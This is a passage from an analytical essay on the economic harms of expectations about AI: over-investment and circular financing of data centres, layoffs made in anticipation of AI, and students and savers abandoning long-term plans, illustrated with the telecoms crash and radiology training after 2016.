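| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | GDP added by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
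|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The average gain is about 26% of GDP, and more than half of that comes from the singularity scenario. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances to represent the greatest possible uncertainty about whether each jump happens, not as forecasts. For the years after 2030, they instead estimate the chance of further jumps from share prices, which imply about one every 25 years.

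In the moderate scenario, the productivity jump that justified the spending up to 2027 happens. Yearly investment still falls by about 60% from its 2027 level, because companies have finished expanding and only need to replace old equipment. A chip maker that borrowed to build factories for 2027 demand could go bankrupt even though AI raised productivity as much as its customers expected.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that they measured managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. They also point out that in a race where the winner takes most of the market, companies may together build too much. If five companies each build enough for 40% of the market, they have built twice what it needs, even if each forecast the total correctly. Citing the 2.7 figure as evidence that the spending is wise would be circular, because the calculation assumes that it is.

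### Debt and circular financing

Hyperscalers used to pay for most of their data centres out of profits, but that began to change as projects grew. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside investors, mostly as debt.

A year later, the Bank expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this total includes leases, guarantees and purchase commitments, and that a company that owes rent on a building also gets to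 use it, so the total is not a forecast of losses.

Many of these commitments are hard for outsiders to see. A hyperscaler can arrange for a separate company (a special purpose vehicle) to borrow the money and own the data centre. The hyperscaler then leases the data centre and guarantees part of the debt. The loan may not appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet, but the hyperscaler may still have to pay if demand for AI is lower than expected.

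In circular financing, a supplier gives its customer the money to buy the supplier's own products. Storm (2026) reports in *Russell's Teapot* that OpenAI raised $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia in February 2026. OpenAI also committed to spending $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services and to using three gigawatts of Nvidia's computing equipment. Of Amazon's money, $35 billion depended on OpenAI either achieving AGI or selling shares to the public by the end of the year.

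Such deals can be sensible. Car makers lend to people who buy their cars, and Nvidia knows better than most banks what its chips are worth. But suppose a chip maker invests $10 million in a start-up, which spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $4 million to make. The chip maker reports a $10 million sale and owns a stake that it values at $10 million, although no money has come in from outside. If the start-up fails, the chip maker loses both the stake and a customer. Other investors may also have treated the sale as evidence of demand and lent more to the whole industry.

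The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area has become more likely to spread to others. It also says that AI investment may be helping to push up interest rates around the world. If so, a family renewing its mortgage may pay more because of the boom, even if it owns no AI shares. Such an effect would agree with Caballero's revised model, in which rates rise during the construction boom and fall only afterwards. However, war in the Middle East has also pushed up energy prices and interest rates, and the Bank doesn't say how much of the rise in rates is due to AI.

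### The share falls of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's "AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months". In one later week of November, according to Morningstar, the companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in market value before prices partly recovered. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s "Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month". The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to slightly below its level of a month earlier, according to Xinhua's "U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens".

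The first of these falls came on the day METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which suggested that AI progress was speeding up. Reuters, in "Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year", reported that investors were worried about financing, about returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction. One day's trading proves little, but it shows that AI shares can fall sharply without any sign that the technology is stalling.

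So far the damage has stayed mostly within the industry. The Bank of England found limited effects on other markets and described the UK financial system as resilient, though lower-rated AI borrowers paid more for credit. But share prices could fall much further. According to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), the Bank thought shares still looked expensive on some measures and depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits investors expected from AI.

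People with ordinary pension savings are exposed too. In April, Storm reported that Nvidia made up more than 8% of the S&P 500, so an American with $100,000 in a fund that follows this index had over $8,000 in one chip maker, probably without having thought about it. Losing half of that could still leave someone who bought the fund ten years ago well ahead, but not someone who bought at the peak and retires next year.

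Lenders can lose money whether AI succeeds slowly or quickly. Private credit funds, which lend to companies but are not banks, have financed both data centres and software companies. The data centres may default if AI profits come late, and the software companies may default if AI succeeds quickly and customers stop paying for older software. In February 2026, share prices fell after Citrini Research, a small analysis firm, published a fictional account of 2028 in which very capable AI leads to mass unemployment and a credit crisis.

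The wider economy now also depends on data centre construction. Storm attributes half of US growth in 2025 to data centre investment, while Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate of about a fifth for the year to the last quarter. Even if the lower figure is right, a sudden stop in construction would affect electricians and steelmakers who have no other connection to AI.

### Storm's case that this is a bubble

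Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued in April 2026 that the AI bubble was close to bursting. Part of his argument was that OpenAI would probably run short of cash during 2026 and couldn't get through 2027 even with its new funding. The company expected to need $665 billion by 2030 to train and run its models, but had about $17.5 billion in cash at the end of 2025.

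He also argues that companies are buying chips faster than anyone can build places to use them. Only a third of the data centres announced in the United States were under construction. A company that spends $10 billion on chips but can't get the electrical transformers to run them earns nothing while the chips go out of date. A company called Fermi planned the world's largest data centre campus in Amarillo, Texas. It stopped work and dismissed workers in February because it lacked permits and funding, and it hadn't found any tenants. Its shares had fallen by more than 80% since it went public in October 2025, and these losses are a small-scale example of belief-caused harm.

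The rest of Storm's case depends on claims about what AI can't do. He calls AGI an impossibility and says the best model completed only 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI on real freelance work. By November, Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that its latest model had reached 41.3%. An earlier paper by Storm, *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, argued that the bubble was about to burst because language models had already peaked, but they have kept improving since then.

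The financial argument doesn't depend on those claims. The data centre that earned 90 and owed 125 lost money because its revenue came late, and would have done so however capable the models became. Storm also cites a survey in which about 80% of 6,000 firms reported no measurable effect of AI on their productivity or employment over three years. This suggests that customers may take longer to benefit than lenders have allowed for, though it is weak evidence of what models can do now. Faster progress can even hurt investors, if new chips make old ones obsolete sooner or a cheaper rival starts a price war.

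Some of Storm's evidence supports the opposite conclusion. He reports that OpenAI had to buy extra computing power at high last-minute prices in 2025 because more people were using its chatbots than it had expected. This suggests a shortage of working data centres rather than customers. If so, the companies that finish building first may do very well, and those whose projects are late will bear most of the losses.

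### The telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to prepare for the growth of the internet. People in the industry, especially at WorldCom, often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold each year. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it was doubling only about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the first rate and 8-fold at the second. The internet could change the world at either rate, but only the faster one would have filled the cables that companies were laying.

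Estimates in 2001 suggested that less than 5% of the optical fibre in American long-distance networks was carrying any traffic. Circular financing made the crash worse. Lucent, which made telecoms equipment, had committed about $8 billion in loans and guarantees to help customers buy its products, and it lost both loans and sales when those customers failed. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in US history at the time. Common estimates from that year put the industry's losses at about $2 trillion in market value and 500,000 jobs. Accounting fraud contributed to the crash along with mistaken forecasts, since WorldCom had hidden billions of dollars of costs.

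Global Crossing, which had built a fibre network under the Atlantic and Pacific, listed assets of $22 billion when it went bankrupt in January 2002. That August, two Asian companies agreed to pay $250 million for a 61.5% stake. The fibre stayed useful, and new owners could charge far less for it than the original builders had planned. Cheap capacity later helped make online video possible. The Nasdaq did not return to its March 2000 peak until 2015, by which time the internet had fulfilled many of the hopes people had for it in the 1990s.

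Today's boom is larger than the telecoms boom. Wachter and Wachter estimate that telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP, compared with a forecast 2.4% for AI in 2026 (the AI figure includes some spending abroad). But the biggest spenders are financially much stronger than the telecoms companies were. Microsoft and Alphabet have large profits from other businesses and could survive several bad years. Smaller data centre companies that have borrowed heavily and depend on a few customers are more like the telecoms companies.

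### Who pays for a "productive bubble"

Some people reply that a bubble can be worth having because it leads investors to fund things that society keeps using after the investors lose their money. In Caballero's revised model, a temporary overvaluation funds capital that remains after prices fall. Investors take the losses, and wages never drop below their starting level, even if the boom fails. With his illustrative numbers, a successful boom raises wages by about 3%, while workers' share of total income falls from 67% to 62%.

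However, the workers in this model own no shares and can't become unemployed, so it leaves out losses like those of a telecoms engineer who lost her job in 2001 along with a pension invested in her employer's stock. Caballero also finds that investors overshoot, because a belief that fades has to start out stronger than necessary, and that a smaller, steadier push would build the same capital at a lower cost.

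AI hardware also leaves less behind than fibre did. Fibre can carry traffic for decades, and its owners can increase its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. Suppose a data centre costs 100, with 60 spent on chips that last five years and 40 on buildings and power connections that lose 5% of their value each year. After five years, about 31 of the original 100 is left. Trained staff and new research will last too, and people will have used the AI in the meantime, so the reply has some merit, but it is weakest for chips that sit in a warehouse until they are obsolete.

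Households may also pay through their electricity bills. A regulated American utility usually recovers the cost of a new power plant from all its customers over several decades. Suppose it spends $1 billion on a plant for several data centres and has to recover about $90 million a year for 30 years. If the data centres never open and no one else needs the power, 500,000 households would each pay about $180 a year for the unused plant.

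Forecasts can raise electricity bills before anyone builds a power plant. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, holds auctions to pay power stations to be available in a future year. Its independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one auction. Customers pay that money even if some of the expected data centres never open. Some companies generate their own power instead of waiting for the grid. Storm reports that Elon Musk's xAI ran 35 gas turbines in Memphis without an air permit, exposing neighbours to the pollution.

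New demand for electricity doesn't always raise prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in 2025 that states where electricity use had grown fastest had tended to see smaller price rises, because more customers were sharing the cost of the same grid. But the cost is shared this way only if the expected demand arrives. In 2025 Ohio's regulators made new large data centres in AEP Ohio's area pay for at least 85% of the power they had reserved, for up to 12 years, even if they used less. Developers' requests for connections then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

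## Employers who cut jobs before AI can do the work

A company that has spent heavily on AI needs to show investors savings, and cutting jobs is one of the quickest ways to produce them. Other companies cut jobs because their managers expect AI to do the work soon. If AI takes longer than they expect to become capable of the work, people lose their pay, and their work falls on the remaining staff or doesn't get done.

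### When an early cut makes sense

Suppose a support worker costs $60,000 a year and does work worth $80,000. Her manager thinks software can already do her job. If he is right, dismissing her saves $60,000 in the first year, ignoring the price of the software. If he is wrong and takes a year to admit it, the company loses the $20,000 difference between the value of her work and her salary, and spends perhaps $40,000 recruiting and training a replacement. Dismissing her therefore makes financial sense if he is more than 50% sure.

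The employer could instead keep the employee for three months while he tests the software. That costs $15,000 if the software works and avoids a loss of $60,000 if it doesn't. He should run the test unless he is at least 80% sure the software will work, even without counting what she would lose if he cut her job.

Managers have some good reasons to start early. A company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave can avoid mass layoffs, but this takes years. According to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, Procter & Gamble plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Such a long plan depends on a forecast, but the company can slow the cuts if the automation is late.

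Decisions about trainees depend even more on forecasts. Suppose that for the first two years a trainee costs $20,000 a year more than she produces, and after that she produces $15,000 a year more than she costs until AI takes over the job.

| Average gain to the company per trainee | AI takes over after 4 years | AI takes over after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| All trainees stay | −$10,000 | $80,000 |
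| Half leave for other employers after two years | −$25,000 | $20,000 |

If every trainee stays, hiring is profitable unless the chance of the early date exceeds 89%. If half leave, hiring stops being profitable once that chance exceeds 44%, because other employers get much of the benefit of the company's training. Between those two figures, each company does best by not training anyone, although the industry as a whole would gain from the training. If AI can't do the work by the forecast date, the companies that stopped training will all be short of experienced staff at the same time, and new hires will need years to gain that experience.

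### The survey of 1,006 executives

In December 2025, Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries about AI, including its effect on their workforce. The two co-founded the advisory firm Return on AI Institute, whose press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), reports that nearly 90% of organisations had already cut jobs or held back hiring in anticipation of AI. Their January article in *Harvard Business Review* gives more detail.

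| What the organisation had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Small or moderate job cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
| Large job cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hired fewer people than normal in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Large job cuts because of AI already in use | 2% |

The "thirty times" in the press release's title seems to come from dividing the 60% who cut jobs in anticipation by the 2% who made large cuts because of working AI. That comparison is unfair because the 60% includes small cuts and the 2% doesn't. The ratio for large cuts alone is about ten, which is still striking. The full report calls the cuts "actual or planned", according to Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, so some may not have happened yet.

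Executives know what they decided but may not be honest about why. One who cut jobs because sales fell might prefer to say he was preparing for AI, especially in a questionnaire about AI. The survey also counted organisations, not jobs, so it can't show how many people were affected. The institute has an interest in the result too, since it sells advice on getting value from AI and its partner, Scaled Agile, sells training.

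Other surveys found far fewer cuts. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, only 14% of respondents in 2026 said that AI had reduced their organisation's headcount over the previous year. Most of the 6,000 firms in the survey that Storm cites had also seen no measurable effect on employment. Company size may explain part of the difference. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) that larger companies anticipate cuts because of AI, while smaller ones expect to add a few jobs. Still, 60% is probably too high for employers in general.

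McKinsey's survey supports Davenport and Srinivasan's view that expectations have exceeded results. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount within a year, more than twice the share who later reported that it had. In 2026, 39% expected cuts over the next year. But many managers who expected to cut jobs evidently waited, so their forecasts did not lead to job losses.

### AI-washing and sincere early belief

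Critics often accuse companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. According to *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026), the research firm Forrester uses the term both for citing AI to justify layoffs made for other reasons and for cutting jobs too early in the hope of savings from AI. Sam Altman uses it only for blaming AI for layoffs that companies "would otherwise do". His narrower meaning is more useful here because it covers only pretexts. A company that uses AI as a pretext would have cut the same jobs even if its managers had expected nothing from AI, so the expectation caused the harm only when a company sincerely expected too much and cut jobs it would otherwise have kept.

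Some companies cut jobs to pay for AI. Woollacott (2026), in *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments*, reports research by the advisory firm Gartner in which 54% of larger businesses planned to fund AI by cutting costs and reducing sales and administrative staff. Expectations about AI can cause these job losses even if nobody thinks AI will do the dismissed people's work, because the company gives up that work for profits it expects from AI elsewhere.

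Amazon shows how hard it can be to tell these motives apart. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. The company cut 14,000 jobs that October and 16,000 more in January 2026. Jassy could have used AI as a pretext, since he had already predicted cuts because of it. Instead, Zillman reports, he blamed "culture" and too many layers of management after the first round, although Amazon was also looking for savings as it prepared to spend over $200 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres.

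In other cases, AI has taken over the work. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, said the company had cut its customer service staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 after AI agents began handling conversations, according to CFO Dive. If the agents handle them well, those cuts are an effect of AI itself rather than of a forecast.

### Announced layoffs and workers' own accounts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the layoffs American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld reports 692,510 announced cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of these, or 21%, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report. The number blamed on AI was 160% higher than in the same months of 2025. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job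 cuts* (2026) notes that nobody independently checks the reasons employers give.

Laid-off workers rarely name AI as the reason they lost their jobs. In February 2026 the polling company Gallup asked people who were unemployed because of a layoff to give the main reason for it in their own words. Only 1% named AI or automation, according to James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. The sample included 660 laid-off people, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026), so 1% was about seven people. Many others cited restructuring or cost-cutting, and AI may have been a reason for some of those decisions without the workers knowing it.

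The 21% and 1% figures describe different sets of layoffs, so the gap between them doesn't show that employers are lying. Challenger counts only announced cuts. James and Pendell cite official figures of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026. At that rate there would be about 21 million in 11 months, and the 142,393 cuts blamed on AI would be about 0.7% of them. So even if every employer had told the truth, and had told the workers too, we would expect only about 1% of laid-off workers to name AI.

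Gallup's finding is therefore good evidence that AI is a minor cause of layoffs overall, but weak evidence about whether employers use it as a pretext. It also excludes people whom companies never hired. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 29% of organisations had only slowed their hiring, which would not have added anyone to Gallup's sample.

### Whether the cuts pay off

In *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, Ma (2026) argues that layoffs blamed on AI undermine the productivity gains that companies want from it. Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues examined five years of announcements by American public companies, along with financial results, millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and about 10,000 earnings call transcripts. After a company announced such layoffs, its employees wrote much more negatively about AI. Companies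 whose employees were more negative about AI also tended to be less productive, while managers' optimism had no significant relationship with productivity. Share prices hardly moved on average when companies announced the layoffs.

Frightened employees may well avoid tools that could replace them, or keep quiet about ways to use them better. But a badly run company can have low productivity, unhappy staff and layoffs all at once, without any of them causing the others. People who write Glassdoor reviews may also be unusually angry. The share price result is weak evidence of whether the cuts were profitable, because prices respond mainly to surprises, and investors may have already expected the cuts.

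Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of the companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had reduced their workforce, according to *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026). Companies with high returns from the technology were about as likely to have made cuts as those with low returns or losses.

The cuts may still have helped. If struggling companies were more likely to cut jobs, and the cuts raised their returns to the average, Gartner would find no relationship between cuts and returns. The survey is still evidence against the idea that cutting jobs is a reliable way to profit from AI. Neither study compares companies that cut early with companies that waited until the AI worked, which is the comparison that matters most here.

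### Companies that hired people back

Rehiring is more direct evidence that a cut was a mistake. In a survey by Careerminds, which, like Challenger, provides services to companies making layoffs, nearly a third of employers that had cut jobs because of AI said they had refilled between a quarter and half of them. Another 35.6% said they had refilled more than half. Human Resources Director's article on the warning to employers adds that some leaders said their AI tools had underperformed or needed more human judgement than expected. The figures are self-reported, and a company may refill a job because business has improved.

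Two companies publicly reversed staffing decisions they had based on AI. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The workers' union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and let the workers keep their jobs. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had stopped hiring and said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting for customer service again. It kept the assistant, so its mistake was overestimating how much the AI could do alone rather than using it at all.

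### Fewer jobs for beginners

A company can stop hiring beginners without announcing a layoff, and the people it would have hired never find out. In a survey by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, the share of chief executives planning to reduce junior roles rose from 17% to 43% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. However, companies that reported better returns from AI were somewhat more likely than others to be shifting towards junior staff.

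Employment has fallen among some young workers, but the cause is uncertain. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a review by Stanford economists, describes a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The study found that employment has fallen among young software developers and customer service workers since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while older people in the same jobs have done much better. But American interest rates began rising in March 2022, and two other studies found that hiring in such occupations was already falling before ChatGPT came out, so expectations about ChatGPT can't explain that part of the fall. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues controlled for more of the possible causes, the decline became notable only from 2024, when AI was better and far more employers had heard what it might soon do.

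A bad start to a career can lower someone's earnings long after employers correct their forecasts. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap took around ten years to close. A hiring freeze based on a mistaken forecast could do similar damage, although graduates would have more alternatives than in a recession if only some industries stopped hiring.

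### If the forecasts turn out to be right

Most of this evidence describes AI as it was in 2025 or early 2026, and AI agents have improved greatly since then, as their Remote Labor Index scores show. A manager who stopped hiring junior programmers in 2025 because he expected agents to do their work by the end of 2026 may have made a very good forecast. S&P Global found that AI's effect on jobs at large enterprises had shifted towards losses over the past year. Brynjolfsson thinks AI is already raising American productivity, according to Fortune.

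An early cut also does less harm when the forecast is nearly right. If the software in the first example starts working a year after the dismissal, the company loses $80,000 of output but saves $60,000 in pay and avoids spending $40,000 on a replacement. Customers still wait longer for help, and the worker loses up to $60,000 in pay that year, but she would have lost the job a year later anyway.

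The next few years of data could show which companies were early, which were right and which were making excuses.

| Reason for the cut | Evidence from before the cut | Evidence from afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI already did the work | AI was completing much of the team's work | Quality and output hold up without rehiring |
| Managers expected AI to do it soon | Budgets relied on AI that wasn't yet in use | Backlogs, overtime or rehiring until the AI works |
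| The company needed money for AI | AI spending rose while other budgets fell | Cuts include jobs that AI doesn't do |
| AI was a pretext | Sales were falling, or the plan to cut didn't depend on AI | The affected teams make little use of AI |

To distinguish layoffs caused by AI from layoffs caused by a forecast of what AI will do, researchers would need payroll records matched to the dates on which each team began using AI, and the same records for similar teams that kept their staff. Companies have most of this information but little reason to publish it. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a cause. It would help if the state also asked when the system began doing the work.

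## People and governments that stop planning for the long term

Degrees, pensions and railways cost money now and pay it back over decades, so people's willingness to pay for them depends on what they expect of the 2040s and 2050s. Someone who expects AI to transform society by 2030 has little reason to pay for any of them. Employers who stop training beginners, and students who decide not to train, are betting that AI will soon do the work.

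### How a small yearly risk shrinks a long plan

Suppose that each year there is a chance $h$ that AI makes a plan's payoff worthless from then on. The chance that the payoff survives to year $t$ is $(1-h)^t$. A qualification that takes four years to earn and then pays one unit a year for forty years is worth, on average,

$$V(h) = \sum_{t=5}^{44} (1-h)^t.$$

The table compares it with a one-year course that pays one unit a year for five years.

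| Yearly chance $h$ | Even odds that the payoff is gone after | Value of the four-year qualification | Value of the one-year course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 40 | 5 |
| 1% | 69 years | 31 | 4.8 |
| 2% | 34 years | 25 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 14 years | 13 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 7 years | 6 | 3.3 |

At 10%, the short course loses a third of its value and the long qualification loses 85%. People who come to expect AI soon therefore give up their long plans first.

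Small changes in belief about $h$ can reverse the decision. Suppose the student's fees and lost wages equal 15 years of payoff. She should enrol if she believes $h$ is 3%, which makes the qualification worth 20 years of payoff, but not if she believes it is 6%, which makes it worth 11. If she believes 6% and stays away, she avoids an average loss of 4 years of payoff if she is right, but misses an average gain of 5 if the true figure is 3%. Her reasoning is the same in both cases, so judging her decision a mistake requires an estimate of $h$.

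One clear mistake, though, is to use the chance that transformative AI arrives as $h$. The correct $h$ is that chance multiplied by the chance that the arrival wipes out this particular payoff. A student who gives AI a 10% chance of arriving each year, but only a one-in-five chance of making her qualification useless if it does arrive, should use 2%. She would then value the qualification at 25 instead of 6.

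People seem to invest less in their future when they expect to die sooner. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews several studies of life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills around the age of 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who learn later. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. A genetic test is much more certain than an AI forecast, so most people would probably respond less strongly to a forecast than the people in these studies did to their news.

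### Why both abundance and extinction should raise interest rates

Chow and colleagues apply the same reasoning to saving. People who expect to be far richer in 2040 have less reason to put money aside today, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead by 2040 have no reason to put money aside at all. In both cases they save less and borrow more, and lenders can charge a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation). A standard formula for that rate is

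$$r = \rho + e + \gamma g,$$

where $\rho$ measures impatience, $e$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how much the prospect of being richer discourages saving. Chow and colleagues' estimates of $\gamma$ from data on many countries average about 0.5.

With pure time preference of $\rho = 1\%$, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2%. It rises to 6% if people come to expect growth of 10%, or if they expect ordinary growth and a 4% yearly chance of extinction. An economist couldn't tell from a 6% rate which of these investors expected, but a low rate would suggest that they expected neither.

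Expected growth and real interest rates are only loosely linked in practice. In regressions by Chow and colleagues, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. They reply that growth of 30% a year, their definition of the good outcome, would be large enough to outweigh all other influences on rates.

### What bond markets show

In May 2023 the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%, and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) counted low rates as evidence that AGI wasn't close. Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) reports that by mid-July 2026 the yield on 30-year TIPS, government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, had risen to 3.05%. That was the highest since the government reintroduced the 30-year version in 2010.

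Bond yields can rise even if investors don't believe in abundance or extinction. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise across major economies to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, mainly blames governments. He argues that long yields should have dropped when AI shares fell in early November if AI borrowing had been holding them up, but they hardly moved. His test is imperfect because METR published its assessment of Anthropic in the same week, and the two events may have pushed yields in opposite directions.

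The rise also looks modest compared with the beliefs some people in the AI industry express. If all of it, about 1.45 percentage points, came from investors who thought AI would make saving pointless, the implied $h$ would be about 1.45% a year, and the four-year qualification would still be worth 28. Unless something else has been holding rates down, bond investors as a group still think it is worth saving for the 2050s.

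Andrews and Farboodi (2025) ran a more direct test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examining US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If the saving argument is right, impressive models should push yields up. Long-term yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases during which users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their median forecast for AGI to an earlier date. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

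To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and measured yields around them. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, luck alone would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time when they looked 15 trading days either side of a release, and about 13% of the time when they looked 30. This is reasonably good evidence that bond investors react to AI news, but it is far from conclusive.

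It is much harder to say what the investors believe. In the simplest model, a typical release lowered either the consumption growth they expected, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty), by about 0.1 points. Either would be a strange response to faster progress. A 2026 paper by the economist Caleb Maresca offers another explanation. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model with unequal households in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. Caballero's argument that AI enriches people who save a lot also suggests lower rates. Dan Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates things further, because it found that yields fell around releases of closed models but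 rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

Economists disagree about whether a belief in transformative AI should raise or lower interest rates, so those rates are a poor gauge of AI timelines. Federal Reserve policymakers are also debating what AI means for interest rates (Christensen and Rudebusch 2026). If they kept rates high because they expected a boom that came ten years late, people who needed a mortgage in the meantime would pay more interest as a result.

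### Radiology after 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform human radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026).

Some medical students say AI has put them off radiology. In a Canadian survey that Bo Gong and colleagues published in 2019, one in six of the students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said they wouldn't consider it because of anxiety about AI. Cherry Sit and colleagues surveyed 484 British medical students the next year, and 49% said AI made them less likely to choose radiology. Both surveys recorded only what students said they intended, and some of those who said AI had put them off might never have become radiologists anyway.

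Hospitals and training programmes mostly ignored the advice. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts radiologists' average pay at $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

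The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that British hospitals were 29% short of radiologists in 2024 and expected the shortfall to reach 39% by 2029. Many more British doctors apply to train in radiology than there are places, and demand for scans keeps growing, so Hinton's prediction is not to blame for the shortage. When some students turned away from radiology, others took their places. The prediction harmed any students who gave up a career they would have liked, but it probably had no noticeable effect on patients.

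An American radiologist trains for about nine years after college, five of them in a hospital. If training programmes had followed Hinton's advice and stopped admitting people after his talk, the United States would now be missing about five year groups, or more than 5,000 radiologists, and replacing them would take most of a decade.

In surveys by the European Society of Radiology, the share of radiologists using AI rose from 20% in 2018 to 48% in 2024. Hinton now says he was right about the direction but wrong about the timing, and that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

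The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton speak in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his recommendation. I think he is right to, because the recommendation also assumes that hospitals will stop paying radiologists once software reads images better than they do. But radiologists also choose which scans to take, talk to other doctors and answer for mistakes.

Hinton may still be right about the job, since AI in 2026 is far better than the tools those Europeans were using in 2024. But a student who ignored him and started medical school in 2016 would have finished training in 2025. If AI replaced her in 2035, she would still have earned a radiologist's pay for ten years.

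### Students who leave and students who switch

The stories that attract the most attention are about students who drop out. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* reports on one who left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared she might not live to graduate. Her case shows that this fear can lead someone to abandon a degree, but not how often it does.

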